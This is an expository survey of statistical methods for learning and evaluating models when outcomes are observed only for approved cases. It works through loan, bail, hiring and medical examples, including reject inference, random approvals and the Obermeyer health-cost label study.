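If the stricter judge had 12 failures per 100 cases, the model would have released the same number of people with fewer failures. Detaining 20 people at random would remove four failures on average and leave 14. The method is appealing because it only removes people from a group that a judge released, so every outcome it needs is on record. Economists used the same idea to compare a model with New York City's bail judges.

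The comparison is fair only if the two judges see similar kinds of cases. If the stricter judge sits on the days when the police bring in more serious cases, a figure of 12 might reflect good judgement about a harder group. The caseloads also need to be large, because with 100 cases each, a difference between 8 and 12 failures could easily be chance.

Contraction gives no information about the 10 people whom even the lenient judge detained, so it cannot test a model that would release more than 90% of defendants. It also counts the lenient judge's detentions as the model's, which means it tests the judge and the model working together. Suppose the model, ranking all 100 defendants by itself, would have released six of the 10 people the judge detained. Contraction would still report 8 failures, but the true number could be as high as 14, no better than detaining people at random.

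### Estimating the missing outcomes from leniency

Contraction evaluates a finished model. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* uses the same differences between people to estimate outcomes for everybody, which also makes it possible to train a model. The researchers treat the assignment of cases as an *instrumental variable*, the econometric term for something that shifts a decision without being otherwise related to the outcome. Write J for the decision-maker who received the case, numbered in some way. Under conditions discussed below, the chance of a good outcome for people with recorded features X is

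P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(D·Y, J | X) / Cov(D, J | X)

D·Y equals 1 only for a case that was both approved and successful, so the file contains everything needed to compute the right-hand side. With two loan officers, the formula reduces to a fraction. The numerator is the share of applications that become repaid loans under the lenient officer minus the same share under the strict officer, and the denominator is the difference between their approval rates.

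Suppose two officers each receive a random half of a large pool of applicants like the original 1,000, where 90% of those with steady jobs and 50% of the rest would repay. The table shows two ways one officer might be more lenient than the other.

| How the lenient officer differs | Strict officer: approved, repaid | Lenient officer: approved, repaid | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's chance of approval is 30 points higher | 40%, 32% | 70%, 53% | 21/30 = 70% |
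| Approves half of those without steady jobs, whom the strict officer always rejects | 50%, 45% | 75%, 57.5% | 12.5/25 = 50% |

The formula estimates the repayment rate of the extra people the lenient officer approves. If greater leniency raises everyone's chance of approval equally, these people are typical of all applicants, and the estimate is the correct 70%. If it raises the chance only for people without steady jobs, the estimate is their repayment rate of 50%.

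Besides random assignment, the formula therefore requires that, among people with the same form, the effect of a change of officer on the chance of approval be uncorrelated with the chance of a good outcome. The researchers prove that the formula is right if and only if this condition holds. It holds if the file contains everything useful for predicting the outcome, or if the unrecorded factors that influence decisions are independent of those that influence outcomes. It also holds if unrecorded information has the same additive effect on the chance of approval for every officer, as in the table's upper row. The researchers consider the condition too strong for many real settings. An officer who becomes more lenient would normally start by approving the best of the people they used to reject.

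Where the condition holds, a model's error rate can be calculated from the repayment rate for each form. If 70% of people with a certain form would repay, a model is wrong about them 30% of the time if it predicts repayment and 70% of the time if it predicts default. Averaging over all the forms in the file gives the error rate for the whole population, including rejected applicants.

### What the data allow without further assumptions

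Around 1990 the economist Charles Manski took a different approach to missing outcomes. He asked what range of answers is compatible with the data if one assumes nothing about the people whose outcomes are missing. The overall success rate is an average over approved and rejected cases:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1)·P(D = 1 | X) + P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0)·P(D = 0 | X)

The record contains every term needed to calculate the overall success rate except P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0), the success rate of the rejected cases. Because that rate must lie between 0 and 1, the overall rate must lie between P(D = 1, Y = 1 | X) and P(D = 1, Y = 1 | X) + P(D = 0 | X). The lower bound assumes that every rejected case would have failed, and the upper bound assumes that every one would have succeeded.

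For the 1,000 applicants, these limits are 45% and 95%, as in the earlier example. The width of the range always equals the share of rejected cases, so more data of the same kind will not narrow it.

Several decision-makers can narrow the range if they receive comparable cases. Each officer's record gives a range for the same pool of applicants, and the true rate must lie inside all of them. In the table's lower row, the strict officer's record gives 45% to 95% and the lenient officer's gives 57.5% to 82.5%, and both ranges contain the true 70%. The formula's estimate of 50% lies outside the lenient officer's range, so here the lender could tell from the data that the formula's extra condition had failed. An officer who approved 90% of applicants, rejecting only a fifth of those without steady jobs, would narrow the range to between 65% and 75%. A lender that breaks even at 80% could then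 be sure that approving everyone would lose money.

A model can also learn from ranges. The method in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* minimises the largest amount by which the model could fall short of the best possible classifier, given the ranges. With two possible outcomes, this means predicting success for a form when the midpoint of its range is above 50%. In the home loan experiment, this cautious method beat training on approved loans alone, and its advantage grew as the hidden variable influenced the officers more. It even beat the exact formula in simulations where the formula's condition held. The researchers suggest that this is because the formula's ratio is hard to estimate. If two officers approve nearly the same share of people with some form, the formula divides by a number close to zero. However, the officers were simulated, and a real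 lender had already approved every loan in the data, so the experiment shows little about people whom real lenders reject.

### What each assumption buys

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) developed a general method for evaluating models under moderate assumptions, which fall between assuming nothing and assuming that outcomes are missing at random. The analyst sets a limit on how far the average outcomes of selected and unselected cases with the same recorded features may differ, and the method returns upper and lower bounds on a model's performance. The limit can come from differences between decision-makers, or from a stand-in outcome such as how a rejected applicant repaid another lender.

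The arithmetic for the 1,000 applicants shows what such limits achieve.

| Assumption about the 500 rejected applicants | Their repayment rate | Rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 45–95% |
| They repay no more often than approved applicants | 0–90% | 45–90% |
| They repay at most 50 points less often, and no more often | 40–90% | 65–90% |
| They repay at most 20 points less often, and no more often | 70–90% | 80–90% |
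| They repay equally often (missing at random) | 90% | 90% |
| Truth | 50% | 70% |

The most precise answers in the table are wrong. A lender that accepted the 20-point limit would wrongly conclude that approving everyone at least breaks even. The data fit every row equally well, so the lender has to choose a limit based on knowledge of how the officer worked. To check the limit directly, it would have to approve some people it normally rejects.

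Some questions have a firm answer even though the success rate remains uncertain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* considers whether an existing algorithm could be replaced by one that is more accurate for both of two groups without widening the gap between their approval rates. This question matters in US employment law, where an employer may have to abandon a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's legitimate interests equally well.

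The researchers make no assumption about selection. Wherever an outcome is missing, they count the existing algorithm's decision as correct, which favours that algorithm as much as possible. If an alternative still makes fewer errors, it makes fewer errors whatever the missing outcomes are.

Suppose that 1,000 applicants share another form, that officers approved 800 of them, and that 720 of those repaid. The lender's current algorithm rejects everyone with this form. Even if all 200 applicants with missing outcomes would have defaulted, the algorithm makes 720 errors, while approving everyone makes 280 (80 observed defaults and 200 assumed ones). Approving everyone therefore makes at least 440 fewer errors. The same test does not settle what to do about the original 1,000 applicants, because if everyone with a missing outcome in that group would have defaulted, rejecting them all makes 450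 errors and approving them all makes 550.

With two groups, the method finds the alternative that guarantees the largest improvement for the group that gains less. The result covers only yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in approval rates. It also requires the record to contain both successes and failures for every kind of case, so it does not apply to kinds of case that nobody ever approved.

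Under two further assumptions, that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of case has a reasonable chance of approval, the data determine a single set of best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, however the two are measured. The researchers estimate this set with inverse-probability weights and provide a statistical test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The test could be useful in court, but an opponent could challenge it by showing that the decision-makers used information missing from the file.

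### Filling in the missing labels

Another group of methods estimates an outcome for each unobserved case and trains on the completed data. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* does this for medical records in which hospitals treat untested patients as healthy. A model trained on such records will underestimate illness in any group that doctors test less often than others. The paper's example is women, whom doctors test too rarely for cardiovascular disease.

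Their method is a form of *expectation-maximization*, a standard technique that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model to the guesses.

1. Train an outcome model on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to predict each patient's chance of being tested, t, from the recorded features and the patient's group.
3. Give every patient a label Q. For a tested patient, Q is the test result. For an untested patient, it is the outcome model's current prediction, such as 0.3.
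4. Retrain the outcome model on all patients, choosing its predictions p to minimise L(Q, p) + Q·L(r, p·t). Here r is the label in the original record, with untested patients marked 0, and L is the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its label.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

The first part of the penalty keeps predictions close to the current labels. The second checks them against the record, which shows a positive result only if the patient was both ill and tested. For untested patients, it lowers the predicted risk, and lowers it more when similar patients usually get tested. This offsets the original record's tendency to make heavily tested groups look sicker than lightly tested ones. If t is zero, the second part has no effect and the model's prediction stays as it was, so the method cannot learn about kinds of patient whom nobody tests.

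In simulations and a sepsis prediction task based on hospital records, the method reduced the difference in accuracy between groups while ranking patients about as well as the alternatives. But it assumes that doctors choose whom to test using only the recorded features and the patient's group. For the 1,000 loan applicants, it would start by estimating that every rejected person had a 90% chance of repaying, and repeating the procedure could not show that the real figure was 50%.

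### Using a fact from outside the record

If the lender in that example knew from another source that 70% of all people with this form repay, it could calculate the rate for rejected applicants as (70% − 45%) / 50% = 50%. Balachandar and colleagues build this kind of knowledge into a model of medical testing. They assume that each patient's risk depends on recorded features and on things only the doctor sees, and that the chance of a test rises with that risk but also depends on other influences, such as access to health care.

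They add two constraints. The *prevalence constraint* fixes the overall rate of the disease at a figure from public health research. In Heckman's model, a special case of theirs, this fixes the average outcome that could not be separated from selection using the 1,000 identical forms. Under the *expertise constraint*, some features affect testing only through the patient's risk. For instance, among patients with the same risk of cancer, height should not influence who gets a cancer test. In 200 simulated data sets, each constraint generally made the model's estimates more precise and more accurate, but the expertise constraint did not improve the estimate of how much unrecorded information mattered.

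The researchers then studied breast cancer in 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large research database. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those were diagnosed with cancer. Manski's limits on the overall cancer rate would run from about 1.5% to 50.5%, too wide to be useful. The researchers used national statistics to set the overall rate at 2%, which implies about 1% among the untested women. They report that the fitted model's risk estimates predicted diagnoses, that the testing patterns it inferred matched known public health policies, and that its conclusions were less plausible when the overall rate was not fixed.

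The result depends heavily on the outside figure. If the true overall rate were 2.5%, the implied rate among untested women would double to about 2%. The figure also has to describe the same kind of people as the data, and national statistics may not fit women who volunteered for a research project. Researchers can draw on a large literature for common diseases, but a bank or an employer will seldom find a published success rate for all its applicants.

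### When the decision destroys the outcome

A rejected borrower has no repayment record, but in intensive care a decision can create a misleading outcome. Many people who survive a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and their doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they stop because recovery seems unlikely, the patient dies. The hospital records the death, but the record does not show whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment.

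*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them (57%), the outcome under continued treatment was unknown because doctors had limited treatment or another event, such as organ failure, had intervened. Researchers training earlier models often labeled patients like these as having had bad outcomes. A model trained that way largely learns to predict when doctors withdraw treatment, and if doctors then rely on its predictions, it can help cause the deaths it predicts.

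The usual corrections are hard to justify here. Weighting is unlikely to work because the decision to stop treatment depends on the same prognosis the model is meant to provide, and often on things doctors notice but do not record. With 57% of outcomes unknown, Manski's range for the recovery rate would be 57 percentage points wide. Decisions vary between physicians and hospitals, as leniency methods require, but these methods also require that patients reach a particular physician or hospital more or less by chance.

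Shen and colleagues instead used the opinions of independent experts. Three to five experts had reviewed a summary of each uncertain case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories, ranging from no chance to more likely than not. The researchers trained a model on both the known outcomes and these estimates. They used one setting to control how closely the model followed the experts and another to control the weight given to known bad outcomes. They tested the model separately on patients with known outcomes and on those with only expert estimates.

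Models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well could give very different probabilities for patients with uncertain outcomes. A hospital that chose a model by the usual test would miss this difference, even though it affects more than half of the patients. Making the researchers' own model agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on known outcomes.

This trade-off does not show which predictions are better for the uncertain patients. The experts may recognise real differences between the two groups, or they may share the beliefs that led the treating doctors to stop. Using their estimates substitutes human judgement for outcomes, which the statistical corrections were supposed to avoid. No later event can show whether an estimate was right about a particular patient.

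## The case for approving some applicants in order to learn

When outcomes are missing not at random, past records cannot show whether the assumption behind a statistical correction is right. A lender or employer can test it by approving some people it would normally refuse and recording their outcomes. Many of them will default or fail the interview, but supporters of this approach argue that it is still worthwhile because the results improve later decisions.

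In the earlier example of 1,000 loan applicants with identical forms, the officer approved the 500 with steady jobs. From the record alone, the repayment rate for all 1,000 could be anything from 45% to 95%. Suppose the lender also lends to 50 of the 500 rejected applicants, chosen by lottery, and 25 repay. Allowing for chance, the repayment rate of the rejected group is between about 36% and 64%, which puts the rate for all 1,000 between 63% and 77%. The lender needs 80% to break even, so it now knows that approving everyone would lose money.

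With that break-even point, one default costs as much as four repaid loans earn, so the 50 extra loans lose as much as 75 repaid loans earn. If the lender had instead trusted a model trained on approved cases, it would have approved everyone and lost as much as 500 repaid loans earn, whereas the officer's decisions earned the profit of 250 repaid loans. The lender also doesn't need to know what the officer saw. Every rejected applicant had the same one-in-ten chance of a loan, whatever they had said in conversation, so the 50 are a fair sample of the 500.

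### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

The dispute over whether lenders need such experiments is oldest in credit scoring, where many have hoped to use reject inference instead. In *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* (1993), the statisticians David Hand and William Henley concluded that reject inference cannot work reliably unless the lender adds information from outside its record or makes assumptions that it cannot check against that record.

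The main techniques all train a model on approved loans and use it to score the rejected applicants, but they differ in what happens next.

- In *cutoff labelling*, the lender compares each score with a threshold. Anyone with a predicted chance of default above, say, 50% enters the training data as a defaulter, and everyone else enters as a good borrower. The lender then retrains the model on all applicants.
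- In *parcelling*, the lender sorts the rejected applicants into bands by score and assumes a default rate for each band, such as the rate among approved borrowers in the same band multiplied by some factor. It picks that share of the band at random, labels them defaulters, and retrains.
- In *self-learning*, the lender labels only the applicants whose outcomes the model predicts most confidently, adds them to the training data and retrains. It repeats this until no confident predictions are left.

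The example of the 1,000 identical applicants shows why Hand and Henley were sceptical. A model trained on the approved loans gives everybody a 10% chance of default. Cutoff labelling would record all 500 rejected applicants as good borrowers and raise the estimated repayment rate from 90% to 95%. Self-learning would do the same if it treated a 90% predicted chance of repayment as confident. Parcelling with a factor of one would label 50 of the rejected applicants as defaulters and leave the estimate at 90%. A factor of five would produce the correct 70%, but the file contains no evidence for choosing five.

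For a long time, few researchers could test these techniques properly, because they had no outcomes for rejected applicants either. Many tested them on approved borrowers instead. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) trained scoring models with a range of settings and ranked them twice, by accuracy on approved borrowers and by accuracy on a sample that also included people the lender would have refused. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, so a model's rank on approved borrowers gave almost no indication of its rank on the wider sample.

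### A lender that approved loans at random

The 2024 study by Kozodoi and colleagues used records from Monedo, a company that made small consumer loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Monedo had granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, to get an unbiased sample. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers Monedo had approved using its scorecard. Monedo usually approved 20–40% of applications, so if the unscored borrowers were typical of all applicants, roughly 73–84% of the people it rejected would have fallen that far behind.

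The researchers trained scorecards on the ordinary records, using different ways of handling the rejected applicants, and tested them on the random loans. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the share of loans that would be bad if a lender approved only the applicants each scorecard ranked safest, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those approved |
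|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by credit bureau rating | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Cutoff labelling | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Heckman's correction, two-step version | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Weighting the approved loans | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| The researchers' version of self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every rejected applicant bad gave the worst scorecard, even though the label was probably correct for at least three-quarters of them. The standard techniques made little difference. Ordinary self-learning gave a bad-loan share of 23.9%, no better than ignoring the rejected applicants. The researchers' version did better mainly because it first set aside some rejected applicants according to how closely they resembled approved ones, and then labelled only a few of the rest. In simulations, labelling every rejected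 applicant made the training data resemble the whole population of applicants, but the best scorecards came from labelling no more than about 9% of them. Beyond that, errors in the guessed labels outweighed the benefit of a more representative sample.

Even these small gains came in favourable conditions. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so its missing outcomes were probably close to missing at random. The problem would be harder at a bank whose staff often overrule the scorecard.

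In an illustration in the paper's appendix, a simple scorecard trained on the random loans beat one trained on the approved loans on all four measures of accuracy, although the file held about 20 times as many approved loans.

Correcting the test mattered more than correcting the training. On Monedo's data, testing on approved borrowers typically misjudged a scorecard's AUC by 0.12 and its share of bad loans by 3.6 percentage points. In a simulated market where the lender approved 15% of applicants, the same kind of test predicted that 1.4% of loans would go bad, and the true figure was 21%. The researchers propose a correction that includes the rejected applicants:

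1. Combine approved and rejected applicants from the same period, in the proportions in which they apply.
2. Use an existing score to give each rejected applicant a chance of default.
3. Draw a made-up outcome for each of them according to that chance, and calculate the new scorecard's accuracy on the whole group.
4. Repeat with fresh draws and average the results.

This reduced the typical errors to 0.01 for the AUC and 1.3 percentage points for bad loans. To estimate what the improvement is worth, Kozodoi and colleagues assumed loans averaging $375 at 17.33% interest, with half the money lost when a borrower defaults. A lender that used the corrected test to decide how many applicants to approve would earn $29.27 more per loan than with the alternatives, while the improved training was worth $2.97. They describe the larger sum as an 8% improvement in profit, but it appears to be 8% of the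 amount lent. The $29.27 also seems inconsistent with their statement that the gain is at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. Even $21 would be about seven times the gain from better training.

The corrected test does not use the random loans, but they are still needed to check it, because it works only if the existing scores are roughly right about rejected applicants. With the 1,000 identical forms, it would give every rejected applicant a 90% chance of repaying and show no problem. Monedo's scores turned out to be good enough, but the researchers could know this only because they had the random loans to check against.

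According to Kozodoi and colleagues, only the credit researchers John Banasik and Jonathan Crook and their co-authors had run earlier tests on comparable data, from 2003 on. They also had repayment records for applicants whom a lender would normally have rejected, and found that testing on approved borrowers overstated accuracy. In 2019, Kozodoi and colleagues cited their work, among other studies, to support the view that reject inference had shown little benefit.

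### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

An interview costs much less than a bad loan, so hiring is a natural place to explore. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their written applications. The company hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

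The researchers trained two models to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. Both started from the interviews of 2016 and 2017 and then chose among the applicants of 2018 and early 2019, updating as results came in. The ordinary model picked the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model used an *upper confidence bound*, which adds a bonus for uncertainty:

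score = Ê(Y | X) + α·B(X), where B(X) = √((X − X̄)′ V⁻¹ (X − X̄))

The first term is the predicted chance of being hired. X̄ is the average applicant, and V adds up how much past interviewees varied on each feature and combination of features. B is therefore large for applicants whose features were rare among past interviewees. The researchers set α to 1.96, so the score is roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval.

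If a model uses a single yes-or-no feature, and 130 of 2,600 past interviewees had it, the bonus α·B is 0.17 for a new applicant who has the feature and 0.01 for one who does not. The applicant with the feature would be chosen even if their predicted chance of being hired were 15 percentage points lower. After the company interviews another 130 people with the feature, the bonus for applicants who have it falls to 0.12.

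| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The exploring model had no instruction to favour any group. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from it, the Black and Hispanic share of the applicants it selected fell to 14%, still above the share among recruiters' selections. The estimated hiring rate also fell slightly.

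The researchers could not observe either model's hiring rate directly, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose. They estimated the rates by weighting the applicants it did interview, which assumes that recruiters had no useful unrecorded information. That assumption is more plausible here than in lending or bail, since the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that was not in the data. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones. If recruiters had been good at spotting talent that the data missed, the strict recruiters' choices should have been hired more often.

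A second check used applicants who got an interview only because they happened to be assigned to a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5% of those whom the exploring model scored highly and 6.3% of the others. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the check supports the researchers' conclusion only weakly.

#### Being hired is also a human decision

The study measures quality by whether the company hired someone, which is another human decision. If interviewers share the recruiters' prejudices, a model that predicts hiring will learn those prejudices, and exploring will only help it learn them better.

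Li and colleagues accept that they have no objective measure of quality, and interpret their results as showing whether a model can improve the company's choices by the company's own standards. They avoid the cruder mistake of training on the recruiters' decisions or counting everyone without an interview as a failure. They reached similar conclusions using job offers instead of hires, which removes the applicant's choice to accept or decline.

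The researchers also looked at job performance. Among 180 employees with performance ratings, those whom a model of the recruiters' decisions scored highly were less likely to get the top rating. The exploring model's scores had no clear connection with ratings, but people it scored highly were more likely to be promoted. The researchers warn that these samples are small and highly selected. Exploration can fill gaps in the sample, but it can't correct a label that measures the wrong thing. The objection still stands because ratings and promotions are also managers' decisions.

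#### Did the exploring model learn anything?

Exploring appears to have lowered the hiring rate, which was an estimated 27% for the exploring model and 32% for the ordinary one. Exploring is expected to improve later choices, but the researchers saw no sign that either model learned during the 16 months they studied. One reason is that they were working with old records. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre majors and the company had interviewed only five, the model could learn from only those five. Its estimates for theatre majors would remain uncertain and it would go on choosing them, so its choices may have stayed more diverse than they would in real use.

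The evidence that exploration helps therefore comes from a simulation in which Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018, until the company would hire every one it interviewed. The exploring model detected the change much sooner than the ordinary model, which selected too few Black applicants for interviews to detect it. In other simulations, where a minority group became weaker, the exploring model also detected the decline and sharply reduced the number it selected from that group.

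### How an early mistake can last

A lender that sees outcomes only for the people it approves will correct its estimate of a group it was too optimistic about, because it lends to them and sees the defaults. But if it is too pessimistic about a group, it stops lending to them and gets no new outcomes that could correct its estimate.

Bad luck alone can lead a lender to reject a profitable group. Suppose 85% of a group would repay, the lender needs 80% to repay, and it tries ten loans. There is an 18% chance that seven or fewer borrowers repay. A lender that treats this result as the group's true repayment rate will stop lending to the group and never discover its mistake. Occasional random loans to the group would eventually correct the mistake.

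*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay. A feature x is −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%. The model has a single weight θ, which cannot be negative, and the lender approves anyone whose score θ·x is at least zero. Training on all applicants would set θ to zero, and the lender would approve everyone. But if θ starts even slightly above zero, the lender rejects the larger group and sees only the smaller group's perfect repayment record. Retraining on that record pushes θ to the highest value allowed. The model then predicts, with as much confidence as it can express, that the larger group will not repay, even though the data contain no case of anyone in that group failing to repay.

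The example depends on a very rigid model, which cannot rate one group higher without rating the other lower. A more flexible model might do better, but only by luck, since the data would still contain no information about the larger group.

Kilbertus and colleagues studied learners of this kind in 2020. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* summarises their work as showing that a fixed cut-off can give poor results even when the population never changes, and that approving people with some randomness can improve both the lender's results and fairness.

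The 2026 paper tries to avoid the need for random approvals by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. If people with a credit score of 660 repay 85% of the time, and the rate changes by at most one percentage point for every five points of score, then people with a score of 640 must repay between 81% and 89% of the time. The method then trains the model against the worst case within such ranges. In a simulated loan market, it performed almost as well as a model trained on every outcome. Reusing approvals from earlier rounds without the ranges was barely better than using only the latest approvals.

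The method requires knowing how quickly repayment can change between similar applicants, and data from above a fixed cut-off is not enough to determine this. In the main experiments, the researchers assume they know it. In a further test, they estimate it from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

### Which outcomes are worth revealing

A lender that can afford to learn only a few missing outcomes has to decide which ones. Mansouri derives a rule for the case where the aim is to find out how large a model's worst errors are. Apart from a constant, the value of revealing an outcome is s·d/κ:

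- s is the width of the range in which the chance of default could lie, given an assumed limit on how much hidden cases differ from observed ones.
- d is the difference between the model's error if the borrower defaults and its error if the borrower repays, counting only error above a chosen cut-off.
- κ is the cost of learning the outcome.

In the table, the odds of default among hidden cases may be anywhere from one third to three times the odds among observed cases. Error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the cut-off is zero, and every outcome costs the same to reveal. The model's predictions match the default rates among observed cases.

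| Predicted chance of default | Possible range for hidden cases | s | d | Value of revealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25–75% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 8–43% | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 2–14% | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Approving an applicant with a predicted 50% chance of default doesn't help measure the model's squared error, even though that outcome seems the most uncertain, because the error will be 0.25 whether or not the applicant defaults. The best applicants to approve for this purpose are those whose predicted chance of default is clearly above or below 50% but could still easily be wrong.

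Mansouri tested the rule on LendingClub loans with known outcomes, hiding about 55% of the outcomes. Using the rule to choose about 16% of the hidden outcomes to reveal removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the model's worst errors, compared with 16% when the same number were chosen at random. But when the model was retrained after each batch, random choice gave a slightly lower average error (0.1347 against 0.1362). The outcomes that are best for judging a model's worst errors are therefore not necessarily the best for training it.

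The rule is for outcomes that already exist, such as hospital records held elsewhere. A rejected applicant has no repayment outcome until somebody makes the loan, and Mansouri notes that learning that outcome would take an experiment or causal assumptions. A lender could still use the rule to decide which kinds of applicant to include in a lottery, if it then chose at random among applicants with the same recorded features.

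### Who bears the cost

At Monedo, about 1,300 of the 1,967 people in the random batch fell at least three months behind. The number would have been about 770 at the rate of its ordinary borrowers. Monedo would have lost about $80 per loan, or $158,000 in all, on the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assume. A large lender can absorb that loss, but a borrower who cannot repay may be left with debt, fees and a damaged credit record. The lender also makes some of these loans expecting them to fail. However, about 670 people repaid, and the scorecard would probably have turned some of them away.

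One way to limit the harm is to keep the random share small. The precision of a lender's estimate of the repayment rate depends on the number of random loans, and hardly at all on the share of applicants they represent. Five hundred random loans give an estimate within about four percentage points. A lender that rejects 50,000 people a year could make that many loans by approving 1% of them, but a lender that rejects 1,000 would have to approve half.

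The other option is to randomise only near the cut-off. If a lender breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying, a loan to someone with a 78% chance loses, on average, a tenth of what a repaid loan earns. A loan to someone with a 50% chance loses 15 times as much. Loans near the cut-off also help lenders decide whether to be slightly stricter or more lenient, a choice they often face. But they reveal little about people far below the cut-off, where a mistaken belief about a whole group could last for years.

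A lottery may also give different answers to two people with the same form and the same history. Supporters can reply that this already happens. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, applications were assigned to recruiters by chance, and for comparable jobs, a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. An organization that ran a deliberate lottery would at least record the odds and could give everyone in the same position an equal chance.

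This reply is much weaker for bail. A defendant released as an experiment might hurt someone who had no say in it, and randomly detaining people whom a judge would have released is even harder to justify. Courts can instead compare strict and lenient judges, which leaves some things unmeasured but exposes nobody to extra risk.

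## The case for changing what is measured

Statistical correction and exploration are both meant to complete the record of outcomes. Some researchers object that a complete record can still measure the wrong thing, because the recorded outcomes also depend on human decisions. Police decide whom to arrest, doctors decide whom to test, and managers write the reviews that employers treat as job performance. Suppose a court knew which defendants would be re-arrested if released, including those it had detained. A model trained on that record would still predict re-arrest rather than reoffending, and would rate people as riskier if they lived where police make more arrests. These researchers would rather predict a different outcome or start measuring a new one.

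### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because this help is expensive, the health systems use commercial algorithms to identify the patients who should get it. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

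The researchers had the algorithm's scores and the health records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than white patients, who had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

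The algorithm did not use race. It used the previous year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs for the coming year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attribute this gap to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were. Correcting for missing outcomes would not have fixed this, because every patient had a recorded cost.

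Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
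| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group, to 26.7%. The study's best-known figure is a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5% of automatically selected patients, but it comes from a simulation. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Because it used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any model in advance, the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

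Doctors corrected only a little of the disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the same number of people by predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Training the model to predict an index of health and cost, instead of cost alone, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same features and training process. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity. Because both analyses used past records, they don't show whether the change made patients healthier.

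### Strokes that reach the record

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) argue in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that diagnoses, like costs, are a stand-in for illness, though less obviously. A hospital records a stroke only if the patient seeks care and a doctor recognises it, usually after ordering a test. The patient's recorded medical history also depends on earlier visits and tests, so neither the label nor the features reliably measure health.

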